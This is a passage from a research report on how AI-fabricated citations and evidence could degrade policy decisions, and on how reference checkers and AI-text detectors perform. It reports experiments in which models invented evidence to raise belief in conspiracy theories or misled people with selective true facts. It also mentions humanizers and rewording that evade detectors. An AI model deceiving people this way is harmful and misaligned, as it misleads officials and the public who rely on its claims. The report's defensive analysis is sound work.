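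Once a model is willing to lie, more lying doesn't seem to make it more persuasive. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, and 41% of its claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16 points with 89% false. The models differ in many other ways, but the comparison gives no support to the idea that the biggest liar wins. (GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince.)

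A model can also mislead people with true statements. In the experiments with the first two versions of GPT-4o, even the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory raised belief in it by about 11 points. A model can present suspicious facts without the context that explains them, so checking each claim separately would not reveal the problem.

### People who never find out

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about physics, probability and logic, each with one correct answer. In the first experiment, 123 students answered the questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whatever answer the researchers assigned. On the last question, students switched to the model's answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% of the time when it was true, a difference that could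 easily be due to chance. The researchers had picked the questions on which students were least confident, which made the students easy to sway. Across the paper's four experiments, models were more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

Feedback made a large difference. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to accept a consistently accurate model's advice 67% of the time and a consistently wrong model's 21% of the time. Without feedback, people accepted the accurate model's advice 38% of the time and the wrong model's 48%. Policy work usually lacks this kind of feedback. An official who relies on an invented study of infant sleep may never learn that it doesn't exist, and even if the policy fails, there will be other possible explanations for the failure.

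### Do references make people trust an answer?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got links to web pages relevant to the answer, and others got links taken at random from other people's questions.

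Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to be statistically reliable, so a single citation seems to account for most of the increase. The increase was modest, but people already trusted the answers a good deal without citations.

According to the abstract, the gain "held true even when the citations were random", but the detailed results are less clear. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. In a sample this size, the 0.13-point increase could well be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that relevant citations raise trust and random ones raise it less, if at all.

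Participants checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and checking meant only hovering over a number to see the web address. When they did check, they tended to trust the answer less. Checking may not have caused the lower trust, since people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. When people checked random citations, the answers scored 7.55, no better than answers without citations. But seeing an irrelevant link did not make people trust the chatbot's later answers less.

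A fabricated citation would probably fool more people than these random links did, because a recipe linked under an answer about the moon is obviously out of place, while a made-up title like "Leaf-blower noise and infant sleep" looks like exactly the right study. This experiment didn't test that, since all its links led to real pages.

### Letters to state legislators

Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment in which political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested machine-written advocacy on American state legislators. In 2020, students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, on those letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators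 and counted the replies.

The reply rate for machine-written letters was only two percentage points lower than for human-written ones. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health, but legislators answered about four points fewer of the machine-written letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some letters contained errors that revealed a machine had written them. One began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father", which made at least one legislator suspicious. Current models would rarely make that mistake.

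Kreps and Kriner conclude that legislators found the machine-written letters almost as credible as the students' letters. That would explain the similar reply rates, but so would offices sending a standard answer to every letter without considering whether a person wrote it. A reply takes an assistant a few minutes, and a politician can thank a constituent for a letter and still vote the other way. The experiment shows that machine-written letters can get replies from legislators' offices. It did not measure opinions or votes, or compare the effects of true and false evidence.

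### Officials, experts and opponents

None of these studies tested whether an invented source changes the judgement of an official, a committee clerk or a subject expert. Most participants were members of the public or students, and they answered straight after a short text or chat. Officials may be harder to fool. They may know the subject, and Jones and colleagues found an advantage for the truth among people who were confident of their answers. Officials can also look things up. But a committee clerk with 200 submissions to summarise may give each one less attention than a paid participant gives a chatbot.

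Officials also know that a lobbyist wants to persuade them, but the evidence is mixed on whether knowing this protects people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

An opponent who rebuts the false claims might help more. After their experiments, Costello and colleagues told the misled participants that a model had deceived them, and had an AI rebut the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to nearly six points below its starting level. The chemtrails participant went from 99% to 10%. But these corrections came immediately, and the false claims had already been identified. An opponent in a policy debate has to find the false claims first, perhaps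 months later, and may reach only some of the people who read them.

To test this properly, researchers could give each member of a committee's staff one of three versions of a submission, with its main claim backed by a real study, an invented study or no study. Half of the staff would also receive an opponent's reply. Everyone would have a day and access to a library before recommending a decision. If the invented study changed more recommendations than the unsupported claim did, it would have persuaded people whose job is to weigh evidence.

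## How could fabricated evidence degrade decisions about AI?

A false study can damage a decision even if it persuades nobody, because officials who know that such studies exist have to treat genuine ones differently. Evidence supports parts of each mechanism below, though most of it comes from outside AI policy. Nobody has yet traced any of these mechanisms through to a bad decision about AI.

### What a citation is worth

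Suppose an official reading submissions on an AI bill initially gives each claim a 50% chance of being well founded. Of 100 claims, 50 are well founded, and 45 of those have a plausible citation. Five of the 50 unfounded claims also have one. Even if the official doesn't check any citations, seeing one should raise their belief in a claim from 50% to 90%, because 45 of the 50 cited claims are well founded.

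Now suppose that language models supply plausible citations for 30 of the 50 unfounded claims. Of the 75 cited claims, the same 45 are sound, so a citation raises belief in a claim only to 60%. The table, which assumes that 90% of well-founded claims have a citation, shows how the value of a citation declines.

| Unfounded claims with a plausible citation | Belief after seeing a citation | Belief after seeing none |
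|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

An official who hasn't noticed the change will keep trusting cited claims and accept 30 unfounded ones instead of five. One who has noticed and wants to be 90% sure of a claim before acting on it can't act on any of the 75 without checking, including the 45 that are sound.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how AI produces false positives in science, argues that optimising language models to produce text people find plausible breaks the link between looking convincing and being true. It cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones. Even if those reviewers had recognised every genuine abstract, a reader who initially gave an abstract a 50% chance of being genuine should have raised that to only about 76% after the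 reviewers approved it.

The percentages in the table are invented, because nobody has measured how many unfounded claims in policy submissions carried a plausible citation before ChatGPT, or how many do now. The starting figure of 10% may be too low, since advocates could always find a real study that almost supported their claims. Readers may also never have relied on citations as much as the first row would justify. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, citations raised trust in a chatbot's answers only slightly.

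### Checking takes longer than writing

A chatbot can write a submission with 30 references in a minute or two. To check the references, a person has to search for each title, open the source and read enough to see whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

Few studies have measured how long it takes to check a reference. The best clue comes from the audit of computer-science conferences by Xu and colleagues, in which sixteen research assistants spent about a month looking for 2,530 suspicious references by hand. They checked an average of 158 each, which is about an hour per reference if they worked full time, though they may not have. These were also hard cases, because software had already failed to find them.

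Let's assume it takes five minutes to confirm that an ordinary reference exists and half an hour to confirm that it supports the claim. If each of the 247 submissions to the Australian Senate's inquiry into climate and energy misinformation had 30 references, one person working 38 hours a week would need 16 weeks to confirm that all the works exist and nearly two years to confirm that they support the claims. Senator Richard Colbeck's remark about the limited capacity of committee staff, reported by iTnews, is easy to believe.

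Challenging a false claim can also produce more text to check. Rainforest Reserves Australia, a campaign group that opposes renewable energy, told the same inquiry about wind farms that do not exist. When journalists asked about its submissions, the group sent a 1,500-word reply. It later acknowledged using AI to help write the reply too, according to the ANU Institute for Climate, Energy and Disaster Solutions.

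But nobody has to check everything. Fabrications tend to cluster in a few documents, so a clerk who looked up five references in each of the 247 submissions would probably catch most of the worst submissions in less than three weeks. A committee can also check only the claims it plans to repeat. Software can do some of the searching, and George notes that publishers already screen references this way on a large scale. Checking whether a real study supports the claim is slow. It was slow before chatbots too, but chatbots have made it much easier to produce documents that need this check.

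### When copies look like confirmation

Suppose a submission to a committee cites an invented study of how many jobs AI will eliminate. The committee repeats the figure in its report, and an AI search tool then summarises it. An official who meets the study in all three places may think that three sources agree, when there is only one and it is false. If one citation justifies raising belief from 50% to 60%, three independent ones would justify raising it to 77%. An official who mistakes copies for independent sources will reach 77% without learning anything new. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019), a law article about realistic false recordings, describes a similar process as an "information cascade", in which people stop relying on what they know themselves and pass on what they assume others have established.

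Some of this has happened. When the Guardian examined documents sent to Australian parliamentary committees, it also found that AI search tools repeated invented references. GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing KPMG's faulty report on AI agents. Nobody has documented a case in which a committee adopted an invented study from a submission and made a worse recommendation because of it.

The biomedical experiment by Topaz and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. When the models received passages that had been published with a fabricated reference, they rarely reproduced it. The titles they supplied had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the published fabrications, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

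The two findings are compatible because Topaz and colleagues tested models without web search. Those models could repeat a fabrication only from memory, and a reference that appears once or twice, real or fabricated, is hard to memorise. A model with web search could repeat a fabrication after finding just one published copy. Some of the older models tested had also probably finished training before the fabrications appeared in print.

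*New sources of inaccuracy?* warns of a feedback loop in which AI errors end up in the training data of later models. The biomedical results show little sign of this for references so far, though they can't rule it out for future models. Repetition of errors through search is the more immediate problem, but it may be easier to fix, because published documents are easier to correct than a trained model's memory. When a parliament replaces a faulty submission, as Australia's did with the Bard submissions, it removes one copy that a search tool could find.

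### The liar's dividend

People can also use the existence of fakes to dismiss real evidence, which Chesney and Citron named the *liar's dividend*. As the public learns that video and audio can be faked, including through education about deepfakes, someone caught on a genuine recording can more credibly call it a fake. A company could dismiss a leaked safety memo the same way, or a ministry could dismiss an embarrassing study.

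*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as the probability that a reasonable person would assign to a genuine recording being fake when it has no digital signature to show its origin. The same reasoning applies to documents. If 95 genuine leaked memos and five forgeries are in circulation, all unsigned, anyone embarrassed by a genuine memo can point to a 5% chance that it was forged. With 50 forgeries instead of five, that chance rises to 34%.

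Signatures would help only some of the people telling the truth. If 80 of the 95 genuine memos were signed, nobody could plausibly deny those. But the unsigned memos would then be 15 genuine ones and 50 forgeries, so an unsigned memo would have a 77% chance of being forged. Whistle-blowers would often release unsigned memos, because a signature might identify them.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories about themselves false. In five experiments, they showed over 15,000 American adults reports of real scandals about politicians' remarks, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Some responses called the story false and stressed how hard it is to know what is true. Others called it false and blamed political opponents.

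Against written reports, both excuses raised support for the politician compared with silence, the first by an average of 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Only one of four tests found a benefit against video. Neither excuse reduced trust in the media, though only 23% to 33% of the people who saw neither excuse trusted the media.

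The evidence that people believed the excuses is weaker. In the last experiment, 44% of those who saw no response thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw an excuse. The earlier experiments used a vaguer question about belief and showed no reliable change.

These results matter for policy because most policy evidence is written. But crying "fake" was shown only to be at least as effective as a simple denial, so some of the benefit may come from denying the story rather than from people's fear of fakes. The last experiments took place in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. They tested how people respond to claims of misinformation, not to the accusation that a chatbot invented a study. In another experiment, fact-checking eliminated the benefit, and a committee can usually ask for a second opinion. The weak results for video may not last.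 Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) point out that the usual explanation for them assumes people readily believe what they see.

Labeling a text as AI-written seems to do little damage to its argument. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with a representative sample of UK adults, found that such a label made a text seem less accurate but had limited effects otherwise. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policies were just as persuasive with an AI label as with one naming a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. Neither experiment tested the more serious accusation that the evidence itself is invented.

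Falsely claiming that evidence is fabricated can be useful even if nobody believes the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which is about the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who claims that the audio in a genuine video of an unlawful order was cloned. Such a claim can have "procedural value" without convincing the judges. In policy debates, the benefit would probably be delay, because a regulator who has to prove that a study is genuine before relying on it may miss a deadline. This is conjecture, since the best-known cases in AI policy involve material that really was false or disguised.

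Fabricated evidence can also lead decision-makers to discard sound evidence. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the judge excluded even the paragraphs of Jeff Hancock's statement that nobody had shown to be wrong.

### Is AI policy more exposed than other fields?

AI policy may be more prone to invented evidence than other fields, but most of the reasons for thinking so are conjecture, because nobody has compared the rate in AI policy with the rate in, say, transport or health policy.

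The best-supported reason is that models invent more references on obscure and recent subjects. George thinks this should worry policymakers most, because obscure technical subjects are also the hardest to verify. *New sources of inaccuracy?* mentions a test in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references, but the test covered scientific topics with a broad consensus, which few questions in AI policy have.

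Much of the evidence about AI also comes in forms that are easy to imitate:

- *Preprints* are papers that researchers post online before peer review. An invented preprint needs no journal, volume or page numbers, so there are fewer details to give it away. But real preprints are usually free to read and easy to find, so a clerk can quickly check whether one exists.
- *Company reports* often describe tests on models that outsiders can't use. If a submission misstates what such a test showed, the company may be the only one able to correct it.
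- *Forecasts* can't be compared with the facts until the date arrives. A made-up survey in which experts predict mass unemployment by 2035 would look much like a real one.

Findings about AI also go out of date within months. In a July 2026 essay, George quotes Walters and Wilder's 2023 fabrication rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and adds that newer models still have the problem. The figures are accurate, but a legislator who quoted either one as the rate for current chatbots would be wrong, even though the citation is genuine. An official who notices an odd figure may not be able to tell whether it is old or invented.

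Governments may also have few independent experts to ask. In October 2026, the AI researcher Toby Walsh wrote that an Australian parliamentary committee on AI should have put harder questions to Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. Brookes (2026) reports in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that when Walsh later appeared before the committee, its deputy chair, Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied those questions. Duniam may simply have been annoyed, but a committee that does rely on outsiders for its questions will struggle to spot an invented test result.

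People who work on AI probably use it more than most, which gives them more opportunities to make this mistake. Knowing about the risk doesn't protect them much, as Hancock's statement and the NeurIPS papers showed.

However, AI policy attracts people with the skill and motive to find fabrications, including companies that sell detection tools and campaigners who investigate their opponents. They may catch more than people would in a field that draws less attention. The clearest case so far of invented evidence supporting a harmful decision came from a parole board in Tasmania rather than from AI policy.

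### Reasons to expect limited harm

Officials already discount what lobbyists tell them. If 60% of unfounded claims in lobbyists' submissions had plausible citations before ChatGPT, and 70% have them now, the confidence officials should have in a cited claim has fallen only from 60% to 56%. This is a good reply to concerns about interest groups, but a weaker one for documents that a government writes or pays for, because officials have less reason to suspect their own department's references. South Africa's cabinet, for example, had approved the draft AI policy before a journalist found the invented sources.

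Opponents and journalists also expose errors, and they exposed those in South Africa's draft policy and Hancock's statement in only about two weeks. But we know about these cases only because somebody exposed them, so we can't infer from them how many others went undetected.

Outsiders also can't check the evidence in assessments that are kept confidential. George contrasts court rulings, which an appeal can correct, with threat assessments, which officials may act on at once. A confidential government assessment of whether a new AI model is dangerous would have the same weakness. George acknowledges that there is no public case of AI-generated citations undermining a nuclear assessment.

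Evidence written by people was often poor too. Topaz and colleagues note that reference errors are common in peer-reviewed journals, so today's submissions should be compared with a past that also had errors. Most of those older errors were less harmful, because a reader can usually find a real article despite a wrong page number. A search for an invented article finds nothing or, worse, a different article with a similar title.

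AI can also help people take part in policy debates and check what others say. George expects it to widen access to research, reduce language barriers and help overstretched institutions. A tenants' group that can't afford a researcher could use a chatbot to understand a bill on automated rent-setting and look for mistakes in the landlords' submission. The Black Spatula Project already uses AI to find factual errors and miscalculations in published research.

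These benefits depend partly on how officials respond to unreliable citations. If officials start trusting only the organisations they recognise, they will be less likely to listen to the tenants' group, even if it has a genuine study. They would still trust the large consultancies, although Deloitte and KPMG have both published reports with faulty references.

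## How can invented evidence be detected?

Software can look up hundreds of references in minutes and catch most of the invented ones, but it also flags many genuine ones, so a person has to check the results. Checking whether a real source supports a claim is harder, because it requires reading the source. Detectors of machine-written text have become accurate on ordinary prose, but they don't check whether it is true.

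### Looking up a reference

Reference checkers differ in their details, but most follow these steps:

1. The software finds the reference list and splits each entry into authors, title, year, publication and any identifier, such as a DOI, the permanent code that a publisher gives an article.
2. It searches for the identifier or the title in bibliographic databases, such as Crossref and OpenAlex, and sometimes on the open web.
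3. It scores how closely the best record matches the reference, with some tolerance for typing errors.
4. It classes the reference as a match, a partial match or not found.
5. A person looks for everything that did not match.

Whether a reference is accepted depends a good deal on the scoring rule. Xu and colleagues compared only titles. Their software accepts a reference if turning one title into the other would mean changing less than about a tenth of the characters. Naser gave up to 60 points for the share of words the two titles have in common, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and required 80 points to accept a reference.

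Suppose a clerk tries both rules on two references. The first is the residents' group's invented article, "Okafor and Lindqvist (2019), Leaf-blower noise and infant sleep". The closest record in the databases is "Aircraft noise and infant sleep", by different authors in a different year. Nearly 30% of the invented title would have to change to match, so Xu and colleagues' rule rejects it. Under Naser's rule, the reference gets 40 points because the titles share four of the six different words they contain between them, and no points for the authors or year. The clerk then searches for the article and the journal by hand and finds neither.

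The second reference is real but misprinted: "Walters and Wilder (2022), Fabrication and errors in the bibliografic citations generated by ChatGPT". The study came out in 2023, and "bibliografic" should be "bibliographic". Correcting the title takes only two changes in 74 characters, so the reference passes under Xu and colleagues' rule. Under Naser's rule, the misspelled word does not match. Nine of the 11 different words across the two titles do, which gives 49 points, and the correct author names add 20. If a wrong year scores nothing, the total is 69, and a genuine study is counted as hallucinated in the headline figures.

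Researchers don't agree on how to label a faulty reference. People checked the references in *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for reference checkers, by manually searching databases, publishers' websites and institutional repositories. They labelled a reference as hallucinated if they found no such work or if important details were demonstrably wrong. *CiteCheck* (2026) has three labels: exact, minor and major. Separate labels would suit a committee better because they would distinguish misprints, which need correcting, from invented studies, which call for an explanation.

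### How accurate are the checkers?

Xu and colleagues manually checked 800 of their software's verdicts on model-written references. All 400 references it had accepted were valid, and 392 of the 400 it had rejected were invalid. But in their audit of published conference papers, only 739 of the software's 2,530 flags (29%) were correct.

The software's false alarms outnumbered its real finds among the published references because so few of those references were invalid, not because the software had become worse. About one in 3,000 was invalid, compared with about half of the model-written references. The software wrongly flagged only about one in 1,200 of the acceptable published references.

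Naser had another AI model search the web for 225 references. It found all 75 that the software had confirmed. It also found eight of the 75 with the lowest scores, all of which the software had classed as hallucinated under either cut-off. No person checked the model's results.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five free tools on three documents with 104 references, 33 of them invented or otherwise faulty.

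| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The test was small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. Still, every tool flagged more than a quarter of the genuine references, far too many for a committee to act on the flags without checking them.

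A person can also ask a chatbot whether a reference is real. In 2025, the 13 models that Xu and colleagues tested were right about only 38% of references, which is worse than guessing at random. Newer models do better. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on 2,526 real and false references. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory alone, caught 92% of the false ones but also flagged 16% of the real ones. If 2% of the references in a set of submissions were false, only about one in ten of the references it flagged would be false.

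Giving a model access to databases did not stop it from flagging real references. When GPT-5.1 could search three databases, it caught 97% of the false references, up from 84%, but it also flagged 48% of the real ones, up from 41%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although all three have gaps. Kim and colleagues got much better results by running their own software first and passing only the uncertain references to a model, which caught 99% of the false references and flagged about 4% of the real ones. They developed the software alongside the test, so they regard these figures as an upper limit on performance. They also point out that every flag is an accusation against a named author, which is a good reason to have a person check it first.

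Naser trained a program to recognise invented references from their wording, without using databases. Given one real and one invented reference, it would rate the invented one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, or 83% if the invented one came from a model whose references were not in the training data. The invented references had fewer authors, and only 5% of them used "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones. But most of the references Naser labelled as invented were near-matches of the kind that usually turned out to be genuine, so the program may have learned partly to recognise careless references.

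### Why checkers get it wrong

Many errors occur when citation-checking software first reads a document. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew that finding in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original software had read the papers as PDFs, where identifiers often run into the text that follows them. It had extracted no references at all from 16 of the papers. When İlter read the references from the papers' source files instead, 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated. None of those 13 was among the 939 citations originally listed as "phantom".

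Gaps in databases cause further false alarms. İlter reviewed 326 doubtful references by hand. Nineteen were real academic works missing from the databases, and 79 were blog posts, technical reports, theses and similar material that the databases rarely cover. Policy submissions cite a lot of this material, along with laws, government reports and local surveys, so they will probably trigger more false alarms than academic papers do. An extreme example is the Ukrainian statutes that looked invented because a database was incomplete. The main part of Kim and colleagues' collection is English-language references from five machine-learning conferences, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well detection would work on a submission that cites Indonesian fisheries reports.

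Recent papers are also harder to check. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on papers from 2024 and 2025, it wrongly flagged 76% of real references, up from 41%.

Some fabrications also pass the checks. Two of İlter's 13 had the correct identifier of a real paper but invented authors and an altered title, so looking up the identifier seemed to confirm them. Nine of the 13 distorted real works. Software that compared authors as well as titles flagged only two of those nine, and İlter found the other seven by reading the entries.

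### Court citations

Citations in court filings are in some ways easier to check, because each case has a standard reference that gives the volume and page where it was published. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), by researchers at Princeton University, distinguishes five errors. A database lookup can expose a case that does not exist, or a case name attached to another case's reference. The checker needs the text of the judgment to find a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a false account of what the court decided.

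Liu and colleagues planted such errors in excerpts from real briefs and added false case summaries that language models had written. GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web, caught 84% of the errors, but 41% of its flags were right. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8, caught 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were right. GPT-5 would therefore suit a court that has time to check many false alarms, while Claude Code would suit a court that lacks that time. A smaller share of both tools' flags would probably be right in practice, because about half of the brief excerpts contained a planted error and errors are much rarer in real filings.

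GPT-5 caught some types of error far more often than others. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports earlier results in which it caught every nonexistent case and 97% of the mismatched names, but only 18% of the wrong page numbers. In newer results, it caught 53% of the wrong page numbers, still the lowest rate of the five error types. Free databases often leave out the official page numbers, which lawyers can find in Westlaw and Lexis.

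The test also included 132 correct citations that a search of CourtListener, a free database of American judgments, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it more often checked other sources before deciding. People without a lawyer have the same problem, since a case can exist even if a search of the free databases doesn't find it.

### Does the source support the claim?

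To check support, a language model compares each claim with its cited source, as in the PwC test of deep-research agents, and classifies the source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, is a finite sum of terms. The claim cites a calculus textbook, which is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum, so the claim fails the check.

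Invented evidence is easier to detect when it contradicts its source. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) includes harder cases, in which a claim about a court decision adds a plausible detail, such as the length of a prison sentence, that the decision never mentions. To reject such a claim, a model has to check the whole decision and establish that the detail is missing.

Liu and colleagues' test gives some idea of current accuracy. GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the claims that misrepresented a case, but it also raised many false alarms across the test as a whole. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) mentions an experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, answered eight questions about journal articles with 86% to 98% accuracy. Models are evidently good at finding a stated fact in a paper.

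Deciding whether that fact supports a policy claim takes more judgement. Even people might disagree about how far the hearing-loss study in the leaf-blower submission, which covered adult factory workers, applies to children.

It is also hard to establish the right answers when testing these systems. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* compared eight models and found no statistically reliable difference in how well they judged factual support, which suggests a cheap model may be good enough. But a panel of six language models supplied the "correct" answers. If language models tend to make the same mistake, the test would count it as correct.

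### Machine-text detectors

An AI-text detector gives each text a score and labels it as AI-written if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold mislabels less human writing but misses more AI-written text. According to the research group Epoch AI, the detector Pangram is a neural network that learned from examples, while GPTZero relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much this varies through the text.

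*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages, including news articles, reviews and extracts from novels, and on AI versions of them. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT and 594 AI passages. For half of the AI passages, the model had to imitate an author's style from five samples. The ranges for 2025 show the best and worst results across types of text and, for missed AI texts, across AI models.

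| Detector | Human text flagged, 2025 | Human text flagged, 2026 | AI text missed, 2025 | Plain AI text missed, 2026 | AI imitations missed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0% | 0–2% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0% | 0–7% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 4% | 0–4.5% | under 1% | 18% |

The 2025 figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold to suit the passages they tested. In the same study, an older free detector, RoBERTa, flagged between 31% and 78% of the human text as AI-generated, which makes it useless for this purpose.

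The strongest evidence of a low false positive rate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). The AI-text detector Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a period that the researchers assumed was free of AI text. It was worse at detecting AI text in languages other than English, catching 71% of those examples.

Imitation was most effective in scientific writing, the type of text in Epoch AI's test that is most like a policy submission. Each of the three detectors missed between 24% and 29% of these passages, and Pangram missed 48% of those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

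AI editing makes detector results harder to interpret. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but after a language model had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether these flags are errors depends on the rule the detector is meant to enforce. They are correct if the rule forbids any use of AI, but they would be unfair to someone who had only asked a chatbot to tidy the grammar.

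The same study ran AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to evade detection, and the detectors missed more than 96% of them. Jabarian and Imas found that the detector Pangram still worked well against another humanizer, StealthGPT. A campaigner could try several humanizers until one worked.

Some detectors can also label a text "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI", but the false positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels.

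People who write in a second language face a greater risk of false alarms because they have more reason to use software to translate or polish their text. Pangram's documentation says that AI translations are outside the scope of version 4.1, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026). It also excludes reference sections, where invented studies usually appear. Paraphrasing can cause false alarms too. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine open detectors to flag 1% of human texts, and the worst one flagged 20% of the same texts after they were paraphrased.

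This evidence is indirect, since it doesn't show how often detectors flag second-language writers who used no software. Epoch AI's human passages came from well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, so the same near-zero rate may not apply to a letter a committee receives from someone who recently learned English.

### How often is a flag right?

The answer depends on both the detector and how many of the texts are machine-written. Suppose a committee receives 1,000 submissions and uses a detector that catches 90% of machine-written submissions and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

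| Machine-written submissions | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 8 | 96% |
| 20 (2%) | 18 | about 10 | 65% |

In the second case, about a third of the flags are wrong, falling on people who wrote their own submissions. That share depends heavily on the false positive rate. At the 4% that Epoch AI measured for Originality.ai, only about a third of the flags would be correct. At the rate that Pangram 4 achieved on old web pages, almost all of them would be.

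Even when an AI-text detector is correct in flagging a text, the result shows only that a machine wrote it, not that it is false. Badalova and Mayr call these detectors unsuitable for finding invented references because the detectors do not check whether the references exist. A clerk with ten minutes would learn more about the evidence by looking up a few references than by running a detector.

### Leftover markers, traffic and named senders

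Chatbots sometimes leave direct traces, such as the marker "oaicite", which can remain when someone copies text out of ChatGPT. The Washington Post found this marker in the US report on children's health. Some writers also forget to delete a sentence that the chatbot addressed to them, such as an offer to shorten the letter. These traces are better evidence of AI use than a detector's score, and a simple text search can find them. But a link with this marker may still lead to a genuine article, and anyone who knows about the markers can remove them.

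In a mass consultation, when and where responses came from can be more informative than their text. A rapid burst from a few internet addresses, as in the UK vaping consultation, is reason to look more closely but not to delete the responses, because everyone in an office or university may share one address. A careful sender can also avoid such a burst by spreading responses over many addresses and several weeks.

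Software can group nearly identical comments, which saves staff from reading the same letter thousands of times. But a language model can defeat this software by rewording each comment, as the Idaho test showed. The public may not mind if agencies use AI to group comments. Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E-Rulemaking*, found that using AI to analyse comments made no difference to people's attitudes, though the larger of their two experiments had only 250 participants.

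Officials can also ask the named senders whether they wrote the emails, but they need many replies to assess a whole campaign. The air-quality district in Los Angeles contacted 172 people and got only five replies. If 10% of the emails had been forged, and victims were as likely to reply as anyone else, the chance of at least one denial among five replies would have been only 41%. To raise that to 90%, the district would have needed 22 replies, which at the same response rate means contacting about 750 people.

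Asking the supposed author works much better for a suspicious reference, because one reply can settle the matter, as it did with the epidemiologist named in the children's health report.

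## Which safeguards keep invented evidence out of policy?

The safeguards most likely to keep invented evidence out of policy are a working link to each source, a quotation of the passage that supports the claim, and the name of someone who has read the source. Legislators have paid more attention to watermarks, which can show that a machine wrote a text, and identity checks, which can show that a real person sent it, but an invented study can pass both. None of these safeguards seems to have been tested in a parliament or ministry, so most of the evidence for them is indirect.

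### Watermarks

A statistical watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers can't see but software can detect. One common design works like this:

1. Before the model chooses each token, software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. The software slightly raises the probability of every green token, so the model picks green more often than it otherwise would.
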